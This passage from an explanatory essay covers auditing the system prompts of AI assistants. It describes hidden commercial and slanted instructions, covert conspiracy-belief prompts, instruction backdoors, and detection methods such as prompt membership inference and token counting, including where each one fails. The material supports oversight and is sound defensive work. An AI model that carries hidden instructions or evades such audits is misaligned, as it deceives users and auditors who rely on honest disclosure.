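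Neumann and colleagues therefore suggest a short guide to what the instructions prioritise, with the full text available in the settings. If the firm behind Trip Helper wrote the guide, it could truthfully say that the assistant "helps people plan trips" and leave out Casa Norte. The company that hosts the assistant could produce a more reliable summary from the actual instructions. Even an accurate summary can mislead, because models do not always follow their instructions, and a harmless-sounding line can have effects its author did not foresee.

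A narrower rule would require publishers to disclose only their commercial interests. A disclosure such as "The maker of this assistant earns money from Casa Norte bookings" takes one line, without revealing techniques that competitors could copy or information that attackers could use. It might not change Maya's choice, since "Sponsored" labels had little effect on the people choosing books. The rule would still be useful, because a false declaration is a specific violation that a regulator could try to prove. But it would not help Ruth, because nobody profits from the line about her age.

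For cases like hers, auditors need access to the full text. They can read it in confidence, so that users don't have to, and run paired tests on any line that looks doubtful. Neumann and colleagues list regulators, academic researchers, journalists and civil society groups as possible auditors. They would need funding and could examine only a fraction of the assistants in use, so it would make sense to start with the most popular ones and those that give advice on money, health or work.

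### Checking that the published prompt is the one in use

An auditor who receives a prompt, or a user who reads one online, still has to trust that the assistant runs on it. Levin and colleagues developed a test, Prompt Detective, for a related problem: whether somebody has copied a secret system prompt. The technique is called prompt membership inference. As Kröger and Barkett describe it, the test works like this:

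1. Put the same questions, several times each, to the assistant and to the same model running on the published prompt.
2. Use software to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each group of answers.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, shuffle the answers between the two groups at random and measure again. Repeat this many times.

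If the two prompts are the same, the real groups should be about as similar as the shuffled ones. Suppose only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give groups at least as dissimilar as the real pair. Identical prompts would produce such a result about 0.3% of the time, far below the usual limit of 5%, so the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett adapted the test to detect when a company slants its assistant. They gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 either the same neutral prompt twice or a neutral prompt and a slanted one. Some slanted prompts assigned the model a religion. Others told it to believe a conspiracy theory without saying so, and for these the researchers asked only general political questions. In their combined results, the test detected 407 of 417 slanted prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons of identical prompts. It also made no mistakes in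 50 comparisons using Grok 4's long published prompt, but these involved only one altered version of it.

Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could make the test positive, so a positive result does not show that the change matters. An auditor who ran the test every day at the 5% limit would also expect about 18 false alarms a year from an assistant that never changed. A negative result means only that there was too little evidence of a difference. The test would miss an instruction backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger, and it would probably miss the Casa Norte line unless the auditor asked about hotels.

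Counting tokens is simpler. A company that hosts a model usually reports how many tokens each request contained. If the auditor's own count is consistently lower, the host has added something. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scanned 75 hosted models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, and found that 44% departed from the model's official message format. Only some of these had hidden system prompts. Of nine hosted models they examined more closely, five had extra tokens. Three of the five had about one extra token, too little for a meaningful instruction. The other two had 7 and 25, enough for a phrase or a sentence or two. The count cannot show what the added text contains, and it depends on the host reporting honestly.

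It is also easy to mistake a changed prompt for a changed model. Wang and colleagues kept five models the same and varied only the system prompt. A widely used test that compares written answers wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, including three where the new system prompt was a single space. Their own test, which compares the model's choices among equivalent tools, was wrong in 1 of 15. Using both tests can therefore help. If the wording has shifted but the choice of tools has not, the host has more likely changed the prompt than the model. However, *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a new system prompt may also alter the choice of tools.

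An outside auditor can often tell that something has changed but not what. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, which would prevent accidental gaps like the one in July 2025. To catch a deliberate omission, an auditor would need access to the company's own systems to compare the published text with what the model receives.
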